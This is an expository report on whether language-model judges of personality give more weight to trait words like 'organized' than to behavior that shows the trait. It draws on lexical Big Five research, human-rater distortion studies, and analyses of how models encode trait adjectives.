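# Trait words and trait behavior in language-model judgments of personality

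## Traits, the words for them, and models that score them

Psychologists have long asked people to read a text and estimate its author's personality. Researchers now often give this task to a language-model judge, which in this report means a language model prompted to score a text for a personality trait such as extraversion or conscientiousness. These models learned about traits largely from writing about traits, such as adjective lists, questionnaires, textbooks, and popular descriptions of personality types. This raises a doubt about their scores, which two invented work messages illustrate.

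Dana and Marcus are each running an office move, and each writes to a team. Dana writes, "Hi all, just to reassure everyone about the move, I am a very organized person. We should work out who does what at some point. More soon!" Marcus writes, "Priya, please get me the movers' quote by Tuesday. Tom, the floor plan is yours, due Thursday noon. Also, Tom, I still don't have last week's parking list, so I'll ring you at three."

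Conscientiousness is the trait that covers being orderly, dependable and thorough. Dana names the trait but does nothing organized, while Marcus never describes himself but sets dates, assigns tasks and chases a late one. Going by the two texts alone, Marcus's message should score higher for conscientiousness, and most readers would probably agree. It is less clear whether language-model judges would, or whether they generally score text that names a trait above text whose author acts on it.

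In this report, a trait word is a word or stock phrase that names a trait, such as "organized" or "outgoing." Trait behavior is anything an author does in or through a text that is evidence of a trait, whether or not the text names the trait. Marcus's reminder to Tom is a clear example, because sending it is an organized thing to do.

### What a trait is

A trait is a stable characteristic of a person. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) give brave, stubborn and curious as examples, and note that people infer such characteristics from how someone speaks and acts. For example, we might call a man stubborn after seeing him repeatedly refuse to compromise. A trait word describes a pattern over time, whereas a state is temporary, such as being frantic before a deadline. Traits also come in degrees, so psychologists measure them on rating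 scales.

A single text is therefore weak evidence of a trait. Marcus may have written his message on an unusually tidy day, and a judge that scores him high is predicting that he is tidy on other days too.

### From the dictionary to the Big Five

The lexical hypothesis is the claim that personality differences that matter to people become encoded in their language, the most important as single words. People have to decide whom to marry, hire and lend money to, so they talk about who is reliable and who isn't, and a distinction that comes up every day gets a short word. If the hypothesis is right, the trait words in a dictionary provide a rough initial list of traits.

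Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert drew up such a list for English in 1936. They searched the roughly 400,000 words in Webster's unabridged dictionary and found 17,953 that describe personality or personal behavior. Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, describes how they proposed to shorten the list. They kept words for real and stable tendencies in behavior, such as "aggressive," "introverted" and "sociable." They set aside words for passing states ("frantic"), value judgments ("worthy") and words only remotely related to personality ("lean"). About 4,500 remained, though independent sorters agreed only about 47% of the time.

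To get from a list of 4,500 words to a theory of personality, researchers next used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take a representative set of common personality words from a dictionary, have people rate themselves or an acquaintance on each word, and examine how the ratings correlate. If people who get high ratings on "organized" also tend to get high ratings on "thorough" and "reliable" and low ones on "careless," a single dimension can stand in for all four words, which researchers call conscientiousness.

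Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reported five such dimensions in 1961, based on peer ratings of US Air Force officers, and Warren Norman found them again in 1963. Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981. They are openness (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organized, thorough), extraversion (outgoing, talkative), agreeableness (kind, sympathetic) and neuroticism (anxious, tense). *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces the model to the lexical hypothesis. Goldberg himself studied 1,710 adjectives in 1982, all of which also appear in *Personality Trait Descriptors* (2022), a dataset of 2,818 English trait adjectives with figures on how widely US adults know each one.

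In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) examined whether the five factors came from the data or from the choice of words. They first selected 57 two-ended scales to represent common trait terms, then analyzed seven data sets. They found some version of the Big Five in every set, and the three largest factors were very similar across sets. The choice of words still matters. Saucier points out that many lexical studies leave out strongly evaluative words (stupid, wicked), words for emotional states (sad, angry) and words for a person's effect on others (charming, dangerous), on the grounds that only terms for an "enduring pattern of typical behavioral tendency" indicate a disposition. Other researchers, working across languages, have settled on six factors.

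Only some of the questionnaires that measure the Big Five grew out of this work with dictionaries. A questionnaire item is a short statement or adjective on which someone rates a person, such as "I keep things tidy." *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes two questionnaires that researchers now give to models as well as to people. The Big Five Inventory, from the lexical tradition, has 44 short items that stay close to adjectives. The IPIP-NEO, from a separate questionnaire tradition, has 60 descriptive statements for each of the five traits, such as "prefer variety to routine," and respondents rate each on a five-point scale. These statements are closer to behavior than adjectives are, but they are still general descriptions, and a person can agree that they prefer variety without having changed their routine recently.

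So nearly all the raw material on this route is words about people. The Big Five still capture more than vocabulary. Conscientiousness scores, for instance, predict job performance and success at school, which they could hardly do if they had no connection with conduct. But psychologists have argued for decades over how much human ratings reflect the meanings of the words and how much they reflect the people rated. The same question applies to language models, because they reproduce much of what people know about trait adjectives.

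### How a judge produces a score

To get a score from a judge model, a researcher writes a prompt with a definition of the trait, the text and a scale, then reads the number from the model's output. Researchers differ most in how they define the trait. Geng and colleagues only name two opposite poles, such as joyful and miserable. Their judge sees a situation and a written response to it, and scores the response from 0 (strongly reflects one pole) to 100 (strongly reflects the other), with 50 as neutral. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also score from 0 to 100, but they use a description of the trait and a rubric. They define their traits partly by behavior, for example sycophancy as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness.

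Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had one language model play a speaker with a given trait, then had a different model judge the dialogue. They defined the Big Five for the judge mostly by adjectives, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompts for the two models describe the same traits and share vocabulary.

| Trait | Description given to the speaker | Description given to the judge |
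|---|---|---|
| Openness | artistic, curious, imaginative, insightful, original, wide interests | curious, creative, flexible, willing to explore options |
| Conscientiousness | efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, thorough | organized, detail-oriented, reliable, structured responses |
| Extraversion | active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, talkative | sociable, energetic, assertive |
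| Agreeableness | appreciative, forgiving, generous, kind, sympathetic | cooperative, supportive, polite, empathetic |
| Neuroticism | anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, worrying | anxious, negative emotional expression, insecurity |

For every trait except agreeableness, the two descriptions share at least one word. A speaker that repeats a word from its instructions ("I'm quite organized, so...") may therefore give the judge an exact match with the definition. Dana's message contains such a match, but Marcus's does not.

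Nagao and colleagues seem aware of the general danger. They instruct the judge to evaluate "observed behavior, not assumed background personality," and to give the neutral score of 3 when evidence is weak. That helps, but it doesn't settle Dana's case, because saying "I am organized" in a written exchange is observed verbal behavior, and the same prompt lists word choice among the things to look at. Other prompts leave even more room for treating self-description as evidence. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) collect several from earlier work in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*. One directs the model to consider both how people respond to questions and "what they share about themselves," which explicitly allows self-description. Another only asks the model to guess whether someone who said a given text is low or high on each of the five traits,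 and doesn't define the traits.

What comes back looks like a single number, but a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and so for every score on the scale. A researcher can take the most likely score, often called the hard score, or can average over all of them. Geng and colleagues average. On a scale from 0 to 100 the expected score is

S = Σ k · p(k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ..., 100,

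where p(k) is the probability of the score k, scaled so that the probabilities of all the allowed scores add up to 1. Suppose a judge reads Marcus's message and puts a probability of 0.5 on 70, 0.3 on 80 and 0.2 on 40. Then S = 35 + 24 + 8 = 67. Now suppose Marcus adds the sentence "I am a very organized person," and the probabilities move to 0.5 on 70, 0.45 on 80 and 0.05 on 40. Then S = 35 + 36 + 2 = 73. The most likely score is 70 both times, so a researcher who recorded only that would conclude that the trait word had done nothing.

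Evidence from judgments of quality, not personality, suggests that the mean score is generally a better measure than the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how often judges picked the answer that people had preferred, and the mean did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also found that the distribution of scores narrows when the model explains its reasoning before scoring. When GPT-4o rated single answers on one benchmark, the average spread fell from about 10% of the scale to about 4%, so using the mean adds less information when the judge reasons first.

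The choice of scale also affects the results. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 dataset-model pairs, and each range worked best for at least one pair. Scores from studies that use different scales, such as 4 out of 5 and 75 out of 100, can't safely be compared, and an experiment on trait words has to keep the scale fixed.

Researchers often use these scores in later steps. Geng and colleagues, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues, use the judge to select generated texts that score as strong examples of a trait, then use those texts to locate the trait inside a model. If the judge favored texts that talk about the trait, they would partly be locating talk about the trait instead of the trait itself.

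### Self-report, observer report and behavioral data

Psychologists measure a trait with three kinds of data. Self-report is what people say about themselves, as when Dana marks "strongly agree" beside "I keep things tidy." Observer report is what others say about them, such as a rating from a colleague who has shared an office with Dana for two years. Behavioral data record what they did, such as how many deadlines Dana met last year or how often she turned up late. The three can conflict. Dana may think she is organized while her colleague doesn't, and the behavioral data may support either view.

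A language-model judge is a kind of observer. It has no access to the author's inner life and no record of the author's conduct, so it forms an impression from the text it is given. Nagao and colleagues state that they want the traits a reader would perceive in the utterances, and they do not claim to measure a "true" personality. Geng and colleagues checked their judge against human observers. Four people read 100 of the responses and said which pole each one showed. They agreed with one another on 76% of the responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%. That is a reasonable result for a reader of short texts, but it concerns only how the texts come across, because the comparison used nothing outside them.

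The judge is an unusual observer, however. A colleague's rating draws on two years of knowing Dana, whereas the judge has only three sentences, one of which is a self-report. An observer has to decide how far to believe a self-report. Marcus's message raises a milder version of the same problem. He sets the deadlines by writing them down, so that part is behavior, but the call at three is only a promise.

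### Why a trait word still counts as evidence

Dana's sentence is still useful, and a judge that ignored trait words altogether would lose information. A sincere self-description can be true, and Dana has watched herself for decades, which no reader of one message can match. When people describe themselves freely in writing, the trait words they choose correspond to how they rate themselves on questionnaires, most clearly for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Both are self-reports, though, so the match is little evidence of how people behave.

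How much a sentence should count as evidence of a trait depends on how much more likely people with the trait are to write it than people without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of organized people and 30% of disorganized people would write Dana's sentence in her position. The sentence is then twice as likely to come from an organized person, so a reader who started at even odds should now be about 67% confident that Dana is organized. If 40% of organized people and only 5% of disorganized people would send a message like Marcus's, the ratio is eight to one, and the same reader should be about 89% confident that he is organized. The real figures are unknown, but Marcus's message is very likely the stronger evidence, because a disorganized person can easily claim to be organized, while writing Marcus's message requires having worked out who owes what by when.

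The concern is therefore that language-model judges give trait words too much weight. A judge could reasonably raise Dana's score a little for her sentence. It would be overweighting the word if it scored Dana above Marcus, or if it gave Marcus a large bonus for adding a self-description to a message that already showed him at work. Raising an author's score for writing "my sister is the organized one" would be a cruder error, because the trait word describes somebody else.

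## What studies of human raters show about words and acts

Human raters may also give trait words too much weight. In 1965 the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade warned that it is easy to "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language," and argued that personality psychologists had done so. People who rate someone as talkative tend to rate that person as sociable and adventurous too. Psychologists took this as a sign that the three tendencies occur together in people, as parts of extraversion. D'Andrade thought the ratings went together mainly because the words have similar meanings.

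Shweder (2020), in *Roy G. D'Andrade*, describes how he and D'Andrade developed this argument into the systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that people who rate others from memory confuse which words are alike in meaning with which acts go together in the same people. Shweder gives the example of dependency in children. Observers have found that children who often ask a teacher for help are not typically the ones who seek attention or stay physically close, yet the three behaviors correlate rather highly when raters fill in forms from memory. Similarly, a colleague who remembers Marcus chasing the parking list might also report that he keeps a tidy desk, without ever having looked at it.

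### Comparing acts, ratings and meanings

To test the hypothesis, a researcher checks how closely three tables (matrices) match one another. Each table has one number for every pair of behaviors on the same list, such as advising and suggesting. For the first table, observers record each person's acts as they happen, which shows whether people who often do one thing also often do another. For the second, the observers later rate each person from memory on the same behaviors, and the researcher correlates the ratings. For the third, people judge how similar the behaviors' names are in meaning.

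Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven such studies in 1979, and Romer and Revelle (1984) report the average correlations in *Personality Traits*. The table of ratings correlated .75 with the table of meanings but only about .25 with the table of recorded acts, so the meanings of the words predicted the pattern in the ratings much better than recorded acts did. The tables of recorded acts and meanings correlated .26.

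Ratings of people can differ widely from records of their behavior. In a 1931 study by Theodore Newcomb, observers recorded the behavior of 30 boys at a summer camp and also rated them. The correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was only .08 in the records but .92 in the ratings. Shweder and D'Andrade later had three observers code a videotape of four family members. In the coded behavior, the people who agreed most often also disagreed most often, a correlation of 1.00, perhaps because they talked most. In ratings from memory, agreeing and disagreeing correlated at −.42, as their meanings would suggest. The 1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rank correlation among four people can take just seven values, but the change of sign is what the hypothesis predicts.

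### Objections to the counts

Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that counting acts is not enough to measure complex psychological concepts. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because they needed only a simple, direct record to check raters' memories against. Romer and Revelle then showed how counting acts could produce the whole pattern even if those memories were accurate.

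Romer and Revelle argue that an observer usually files each act under the single label that fits best. Suppose Tom tells a colleague, "You could try ringing the movers." An observer who files this under suggesting does not also count it as advising, although it is both. Over many acts, advising and suggesting will then look unrelated. In the family videotape, the two correlated .00 in the coded acts but .51 in the ratings. Those observers were free to use several labels for one act, but Romer and Revelle suspect that they often used only one.

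It is easy to work out how large the effect can be. Suppose observers have k labels and apply each label once, to a different act. The correlation between any two labels is then

r = −1/(k − 1).

When an observer picks one of eight labels for each act, the expected correlation between any two labels is −.14, whatever the labels mean. In the model of trait words that Romer and Revelle used, "dominant" and "extraverted" overlap so much in meaning that they should correlate at .71. An observer who picks only one label per act can't record that overlap, which a rater can express by scoring everyone on all eight labels.

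Romer and Revelle had eight psychology graduate students read 32 sentences about eight fictional people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting." Four students picked the best of eight labels for each sentence, and the other four scored each sentence on all eight labels. All the students then rated the fictional people from memory.

| Tables compared | Seven earlier studies | Students who picked one label | Students who scored all labels |
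|---|---|---|---|
| Memory ratings and meanings | .75 | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate codings and meanings | .26 | .40 | .71 |
| Immediate codings and memory ratings | about .25 | .45 | .91 |

The students who picked one label reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had reported, but those who scored every label did not.

So the method of counting can create the appearance of distortion, though this doesn't prove that it did so at the summer camp. The experiment was tiny, and its observers never saw behavior. They read sentences that already contained a trait word, so word meanings were very likely to shape their codings. One student's results even give some support to D'Andrade, because they suggest that a rater can preserve the expected pattern among traits while being wrong about the people. This student had forgotten nearly everything about who was who, and the immediate and remembered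 scores correlated at only .11, yet the relations among the traits in the two sets of scores matched at .92.

Newcomb's raters agreed with one another almost as well about behavior that at most one of them had seen, such as making a bed (.64), as about behavior that many of them had seen (.71). He concluded that the ratings were of little value. Romer and Revelle reply that guessing at unseen behavior from seen behavior is reasonable if people are fairly consistent, and that Newcomb gave no data on whether the guesses were right. The ratings also correlated .41 on average with the recorded frequencies of behavior, so the raters had learned something about the boys.

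*Correlational bias in observer ratings* avoided the counting problem by having 50 people rate fictional characters whose traits the researchers had assigned, so the true correlation between each pair of traits was known. People commonly expect some of these pairs to go together and others to exclude each other, and the true correlation could be positive, zero or negative for either kind. The raters' expectations systematically biased the correlations in their ratings. Romer and Revelle accept that such biases exist but doubt that they are large enough to make ratings useless.

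### Adjectives and verbs

The strength of the effect seems to depend on the kind of word raters use. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential contributions of linguistic factors to memory based ratings*, distinguish verbs for particular actions from adjectives for people. In their example, someone in a supermarket puts caviar in a bag, jokes with the cashier and leaves. "Takes" and "jokes" are only descriptions of these events, but "dishonest" is an interpretation that we would withdraw if we learned that the person owns the shop.

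In one study, 225 students in Mannheim imagined a typical extravert, a typical introvert or an unspecified person, either in everyday life or in one of four settings, such as a pub or a seminar. They judged how often the person would do each of ten things, including joking, smoking and disagreeing, and how well each of six adjectives applied, including "talkative" and "reserved." Another 30 students judged how similar the verbs and adjectives were in meaning. Similarity of meaning strongly predicted which adjectives went together in the first group's judgments (.83 on average) but hardly predicted which verbs did (.24).

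The setting also affected ratings for the verbs more than ratings for the adjectives. On a seven-point scale, the students expected the unspecified person to smoke more in a pub (5.1) than in a seminar (2.3). For the adjectives taken together, the setting by itself made no significant difference. This makes sense because we use adjectives mostly to tell people apart, and we expect a talkative person to be talkative in more than one place.

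The raters judged imagined people, so the results show their expectations but not their accuracy. In the published averages, the typical extravert is reserved and not at all lively, probably because the adjective scale runs backwards in those figures. Reversing all six adjectives would leave the correlations among them unchanged. A more serious limit is that the evidence on real behavior conflicts. Semin and Greenslade cite their own unpublished study, in which ratings made from memory using verbs closely matched the recorded acts, but D'Andrade's videotape study also used verbs and found distortion.

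The systematic distortion hypothesis has survived criticism only in a narrower form than D'Andrade first proposed. Ratings on trait adjectives closely follow the adjectives' meanings, and expectations about which traits go together can make ratings less accurate. But critics gave good reasons to doubt that this makes traits an illusion, or that raters learn nothing from what people do.

Verbs and adjectives are the ends of a range of descriptions. Semin and Fiedler illustrate the range with four statements: "A is talking to B", "A is helping B", "A likes B", and "B is an extraverted person". We could similarly say that Marcus rang Tom, that he chased Tom, that he cares about deadlines, or that he is organized. A camera could record the phone call, but each later description adds more interpretation.

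### Traits as summaries of acts

If trait adjectives interpret acts, we need an account of which acts justify which adjective. *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) treats a trait as a summary of how often someone has performed certain acts. To call Marcus organized is to say that he has done many organized things over some period. On this view, the trait does not explain the acts. Being organized can't be the reason Marcus chases late lists, since chasing them is part of what we mean by calling him organized.

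Each trait is then a category with acts as its members. The boundaries are fuzzy, and some acts are better examples than others, just as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists call this prototypicality and measure it by asking people how good an example each act is. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate "set a deadline for every task before starting" 6.5 out of 7 as an example of being organized, "kept a receipt" 4, and "brought a pen" 2. A researcher could then count only the acts with the highest ratings. If Marcus performed 40 of them in three months and Dana performed 12, Marcus would be judged more organized than Dana, regardless of how either described themselves.

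Announcing that one is organized is also an act, but it would probably get a low typicality rating. Words still affect the method when people use the meaning of "organized" to decide which acts are typical, but after that the score depends on conduct.

Acts may also be less neatly organized than adjectives. "Dominant" and "submissive" are opposites in English, but the same person can give orders in the morning and take them in the afternoon. In *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions*, Buss and Craik (1981) reported an anomaly that led them to question whether behavior divides into opposite poles and how psychologists should understand submissiveness. They later found that acts had a different structure from a standard model built on adjectives. Semin and Greenslade suggest that the opposites in that model come from relations between the words.

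### Ratings against recorded acts

The easiest way to count someone's acts is to ask them. *Do People Know How They Behave?* (Gosling, John and colleagues, 1998) tested how accurate such reports are. Participants had a group discussion and then reported how often they had performed various acts during it. Observers later coded the same acts from videotape. Agreement between participants and observers varied greatly from act to act, and much of the variation depended on how easy the act was to observe, how common it was, how desirable it was, and which of the Big Five it belonged to. On average, people's reports were too flattering, especially among narcissistic participants. If people misreport what they did in a discussion that has just ended, we should be cautious about a general claim like Dana's, which is also flattering and covers years of behavior.

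Other people's ratings can supply some of the information that self-ratings miss. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* first documented how strongly laypeople believe that each person is the best expert on themselves. It then compared self-ratings and other people's ratings of daily behavior with an unobtrusive record of how often the acts occurred. Each kind of rating helped predict behavior in ways the other did not, so a self-description is useful even when a colleague's opinion is available.

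Even when researchers record behavior, someone has to interpret the recording. In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, 248 people wore an audio recorder for a week and reported their current personality states four times a day. To judge the accuracy of these reports, the researchers compared them with the consensus of observers who rated the recordings. This is a much better check than another self-report, and it covers 2,938 observations. But the observers were still rating personality, so their own ideas about which traits go together could have affected their ratings. Counting something narrower, such as minutes spent talking, reduces this problem but captures less of what we mean by a trait.

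### The cues observers use and the cues that work

In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, an observer can't see a trait directly and has to infer it from cues, such as a missed deadline, a joke or a self-description. A cue's validity is how strongly it correlates with an independent measure of the trait, and its utilization is how strongly it correlates with the observer's ratings. Observers make mistakes when they rely on cues with low validity or neglect cues with high validity.

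In the simplest case, the cues are uncorrelated with one another and nothing else connects the ratings to the trait. The accuracy of the ratings, meaning their correlation with the trait, is then

accuracy = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + ...,

where v is the validity of each cue and u is its utilization. Suppose, with invented figures, that calling oneself organized has a validity of .10 and that setting deadlines has a validity of .50. A rater with a utilization of .50 for the self-description and .30 for the deadlines reaches an accuracy of .05 + .15 = .20. A rater with these two utilizations the other way around reaches .03 + .25 = .28. Both raters use the same information, and they differ only in how they weight it.

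To apply the model, researchers need to measure the trait, the cues and the impressions separately. Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker did this in 2006 with 96 people, who carried a device that recorded snippets of sound over two days. The researchers related the social interactions, activities and language in the recordings to the participants' Big Five scores and to the impressions of judges who had listened to the recordings. The judges' assumptions about how traits show up in daily life were generally accurate, most of all for extraversion, though the judges had snippets from two days of each person's life to draw on.

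### What trait words reveal about their users

To find out how informative self-descriptions are, Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don’t Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, asked 317 students to describe themselves in about 500 words and to complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They scored the descriptions by searching them for trait words from two lists. One contained 405 adjectives from earlier lexical research. For the other, they gave the same students definitions of the Big Five and asked what words they would use for people high or low on each trait. The students gave 3,900 different terms, and Karl and Fischer kept the 671 that were common enough and clearly enough tied to one trait.

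Scores from both lists agreed with the questionnaire, but the list made from the students' own words did significantly better, so the decades-old list probably misses some of what people say about themselves. The newer list had an advantage, though, because the people who supplied its words also wrote the texts. The questionnaire's wording may also raise the agreement. One item reads "I am someone who is outgoing, sociable," so a student who writes "I'm outgoing" and then agrees with the item has said much the same thing twice.

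Trait words also express approval or disapproval. Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025), in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, point out that we can call the same behavior "meticulous" or "obsessive." They had 187 people describe themselves and others, and kept 876 of the adjectives. Another 456 people then rated the words, each judging a single property, such as how desirable the words were or how easy it was to observe what they described. The desirability ratings clustered on the negative and positive sides, with relatively few words in the neutral middle. About 56% of the words were negative.

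The raters agreed far more closely on whether a word was flattering (a reliability of .98) than on how observable the trait was (.78) or how abstract the word was (.57). Evaluation is probably the part of a trait word's meaning that people agree on most. This is another reason ratings of different traits can correlate even when the acts are unrelated. A rater who likes Marcus may rate him high on every favorable word, while Tom, who has just had his third reminder about the parking list, might call him controlling.

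## What language models know about trait words

Human raters expect certain traits to go together, and a language-model judge may have learned the same expectations. Researchers have looked for these expectations in how models fill in blanks in sentences, how well they predict the correlations between people's questionnaire answers, and the activity inside a model as it writes.

### Adjectives next to a blank

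Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, repeated a classic lexical study with a language model in place of the raters. They started with 435 familiar trait adjectives and 899 sets of human ratings on them, 507 from people describing themselves and 392 from people describing a peer. They then put each adjective into the same sentence. With "organized", for example, the speaker reports that those close to them say they have a "blank, blank and organized" personality.

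Cutler and Condon used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that learned language by predicting hidden words. It represents each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers, which encodes the words likely to fill it. They averaged the lists for the two blanks to get one list per adjective. If the model predicts similar words beside "organized" and "thorough," their lists will correlate highly. They then ran the same analysis as for human ratings, with 1,024 numbers for each adjective instead of 899 ratings.

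The three largest dimensions in the model's data resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Their similarity to the three largest dimensions in the human ratings was .89, .79 and .79, where 1 means identical. By the standard Cutler and Condon adopt, only the .89 match counts as even fairly similar. Neuroticism and openness barely appeared. Agreement was better for individual pairs of adjectives. Only 4.5% of the 94,395 pairs had a statistically significant correlation in the human ratings and a correlation of the opposite sign in the model.

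Some of the disagreements favor the model. In the human ratings, the closest words to "transparent" were "animated," "gossipy" and "meek," which suggests that many raters didn't know what it meant as a description of a person. DeBERTa placed it near "candid," "frank" and "truthful." But DeBERTa also placed "weariless," which means tireless, near "passionless" and "lethargic," perhaps because it ends in "-less."

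Cutler and Condon conclude that raters mostly share the meanings of the words. They don't take this as support for the systematic distortion hypothesis, because ratings of a particular person can still reflect that person. DeBERTa was given only adjectives in a fixed sentence, so a language-model judge can reproduce much of the trait co-occurrence structure, the pattern of which traits people expect to go together, without being given any description of behavior.

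### From stories to adjectives

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh and colleagues gave models 208 first-person stories to read, which GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Each prompt had assigned GPT-4 a high or low level of each Big Five trait and told it not to mention the traits. The earlier researchers then discarded any stories that still contained trait words.

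Suh and colleagues asked another model to describe each story's author with a single adjective. They recorded the model's log-probability for each of 100 adjectives that Goldberg had chosen as markers of the Big Five. Log-probabilities are negative, and values nearer to zero mean that the word is more likely.

Some words are more likely than others whatever the story. In one model, the average value was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious." The researchers therefore subtracted each adjective's average from its value for each story. A value of −18 for "unenvious" would become +2, meaning that the story made the word more likely than usual, though still very unlikely.

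This produces a table X with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as

X = UΣVᵀ.

Each column of V is a dimension that gives every adjective a weight, and U gives every story a position on each dimension. Σ contains the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how large the dimensions are. As in factor analysis, one dimension can stand in for several adjectives that rise and fall together. The share of the variation that the five largest dimensions account for is

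(σ₁² + σ₂² + ... + σ₅²) / (sum of all the σ²) = 74.3%.

Suh and colleagues match these five dimensions one to one with the Big Five, but the matches are loose. For example, they label the first dimension extraversion, and it contrasts "energetic" and "daring" with "quiet" and "reserved," but the adjective with the largest weight is "careless."

Finding five dimensions is also less surprising because GPT-4 wrote the stories from profiles that differed on exactly five traits. A model sensitive to those differences would likely produce about five large dimensions. Cutler and Condon used sentences that weren't designed around five traits and found good evidence for only three dimensions.

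The study is more useful as evidence about behavior. For 90% of the stories, position on the matching dimension correctly showed whether GPT-4 had been playing an extravert or an introvert. The figure for neuroticism, the weakest trait, was 73%, and guessing would give about 50%. The stories had passed a filter for trait words, so the model must have used other evidence. But real people are less consistent than these narrators, which were stereotypes that one language model had produced from trait words. It may be easy for another language model to reverse that process.

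### Predicting how answers correlate

In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know which questionnaire items people tend to agree with together. They chose 249 pairs of items from a large personality inventory, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged," and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict the correlation between people's answers to each pair. They gave the same task to 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and behavioral science, most of whom judged about 30 pairs. They also tested PersonalityMap, a specialized network trained on nearly a million correlations between other pairs of items. Two of the researchers work at Spark Wave, the company behind PersonalityMap.

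| Source of predictions | Average error of one person or model run | Correlation of median predictions with the real values |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | .29 | .88 |
| Academics | .20 | .90 |
| GPT-4o | .14 | .78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .11 | .80 |
| PersonalityMap | .07 | .91 |

Claude's average error was lower than that of about 95% of the academics, and GPT-4o's was lower than that of about 70%. But the median predictions from both groups of people ordered the pairs from most negative to most positive better than the two general models did, partly because taking a median cancels out individual mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues also suspect that the models have a better sense of how large such correlations usually are. Someone who predicts .90 for a correlation of .30 has the direction right but makes a large error.

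The inventory may have been in the models' training text, although the researchers found no public copy of the individual correlations. A more basic limit is that the real values are correlations between self-reports, so the models may have learned only how people describe themselves.

### A map of traits inside a model

A model's answers may not reveal everything it has learned, so Geng and colleagues looked at its internal activity. They compared it with data from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The researchers averaged the ratings for each character, which gave every trait a profile of 2,000 numbers, one per character. If people rate mostly the same characters as warm and as cheery, the profiles for those two traits will correlate highly.

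These correlations are very stable. When the researchers randomly split the volunteers into two halves, the two sets of correlations matched at .998. But the ratings record the volunteers' shared impressions of invented people, including any mistaken expectations.

For the model, the researchers used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They had it act out both poles of each scale in ten everyday situations. One prompt, for instance, told Qwen that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning." As Qwen wrote, they recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes at each of its layers on the way to choosing the next word. They averaged 3,584 of these numbers over each response at one layer, and kept only the responses that their judge had scored as strong examples of the right pole. The vector for a trait is then

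h = (average for pole B) − (average for pole A).

Anything common to both sets of responses, such as the situation or the first-person style, should mostly cancel out, leaving the difference between, say, joyful and miserable behavior. The researchers obtained vectors for 385 scales and correlated every pair, which gave 73,920 correlations to compare with the human ones.

They compared the two sets with the Mantel statistic, which is the ordinary correlation between the matching entries of two tables. Here is an invented example with three traits, which form three pairs.

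| Pair | Correlation in human ratings | Correlation between model vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and cheery | .80 | .60 |
| Warm and diligent | .30 | .10 |
| Cheery and diligent | .10 | .20 |

The human column has a mean of .40, so its entries differ from the mean by .40, −.10 and −.30. The model column has a mean of .30, with differences of .30, −.20 and −.10. The Mantel statistic is

r = (.12 + .02 + .03) / √(.26 × .14) = .89,

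where the numerator adds the products of the paired differences, and .26 and .14 are the sums of their squares. The model's correlations are generally smaller than the human ones, but this doesn't matter, because the statistic only measures whether the same pairs are relatively high or low.

Each trait appears in many pairs, so the entries are not independent and the usual significance tests don't apply. Researchers instead shuffle the trait labels on one table and recompute the statistic. If we swap "cheery" and "diligent" in the model's table above, r falls from .89 to −.42. Three traits have only six possible orders, too few for a useful test. Geng and colleagues tried 10,000 random orders of 385 traits, and none came close to the actual match of .77.

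Some of this match could come from near-synonyms, since a model needs little understanding of personality to treat "kind" and "nice" alike. The researchers therefore grouped traits that correlated very strongly in the human ratings and left out every pair within a group. The match fell only to .71. Agreement was closest for scales with clear signs in behavior, such as empath–psychopath, and poor for scales such as Coke–Pepsi, where it is hard to say how a character would behave.

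Two dimensions accounted for 59% of the variation among Qwen's vectors. One separated traits like knowledgeable from traits like ignorant, and the other separated traits like warm from traits like cold. Psychologists found a similar pair, one intellectual and one social, in a 1968 study of people's impressions of personality.

### What the character names add

The prompts contained a trait word and a character's name, and the researchers tested how much each contributed. On the 220 traits for which every version of the prompt worked, the match was .635 with trait words alone, .707 with names alone and .775 with both.

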